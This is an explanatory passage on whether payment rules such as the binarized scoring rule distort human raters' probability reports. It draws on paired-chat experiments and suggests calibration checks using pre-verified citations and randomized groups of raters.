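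People seem more likely to try out different reports to see what they would earn, or to depart from their stated belief, when questions are harder. Healy and Kagel also had participants answer in pairs and discuss each answer by text chat, which let the researchers see what the pair believed before it submitted a number. Under the BSR, readers of the chats found at least one of these behaviors on 4 of 244 easy questions, 14 of 244 hard ones, and 13 of 183 that asked for a subjective judgment. On a question about the capital of Australia, one pair started at 90, noticed that 100 seemed to give a higher chance of the prize, and submitted 100. Rating a doubtful citation is more like that question than like counting marbles, so a pilot that uses questions with known odds will probably understate how often raters do these things.

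A company can make the test more like real work by adding citations that it has already checked. When raters call citations 80 percent likely to be real, it can see whether about 80 percent of them are, though it won't know what each rater believes. If that holds under flat pay, but 90 percent of those citations are real under the BSR, the payment has probably made reports too cautious. The Pittsburgh results suggest that such effects persist on harder tasks but are smaller. When students had to work out the odds from colored balls, 33 percent of the fully informed group's reports were more than 15 points off, compared with 25 to 28 percent in most of the other groups.

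Opinions, such as whether a reply is condescending, can't be checked this way. Random assignment still helps, because large groups of raters should hold similar opinions on average before they hear about pay. If one group then reports noticeably milder views about the same replies, the payment or its description has changed what people say. The company still wouldn't know which group was telling the truth. Letting some raters work in pairs and reading their chats could help show which, although pairs may misreport less than people working alone. Under the rule that rewarded exaggeration, 20 percent of individuals but no pairs misreported the odds of a fair coin.
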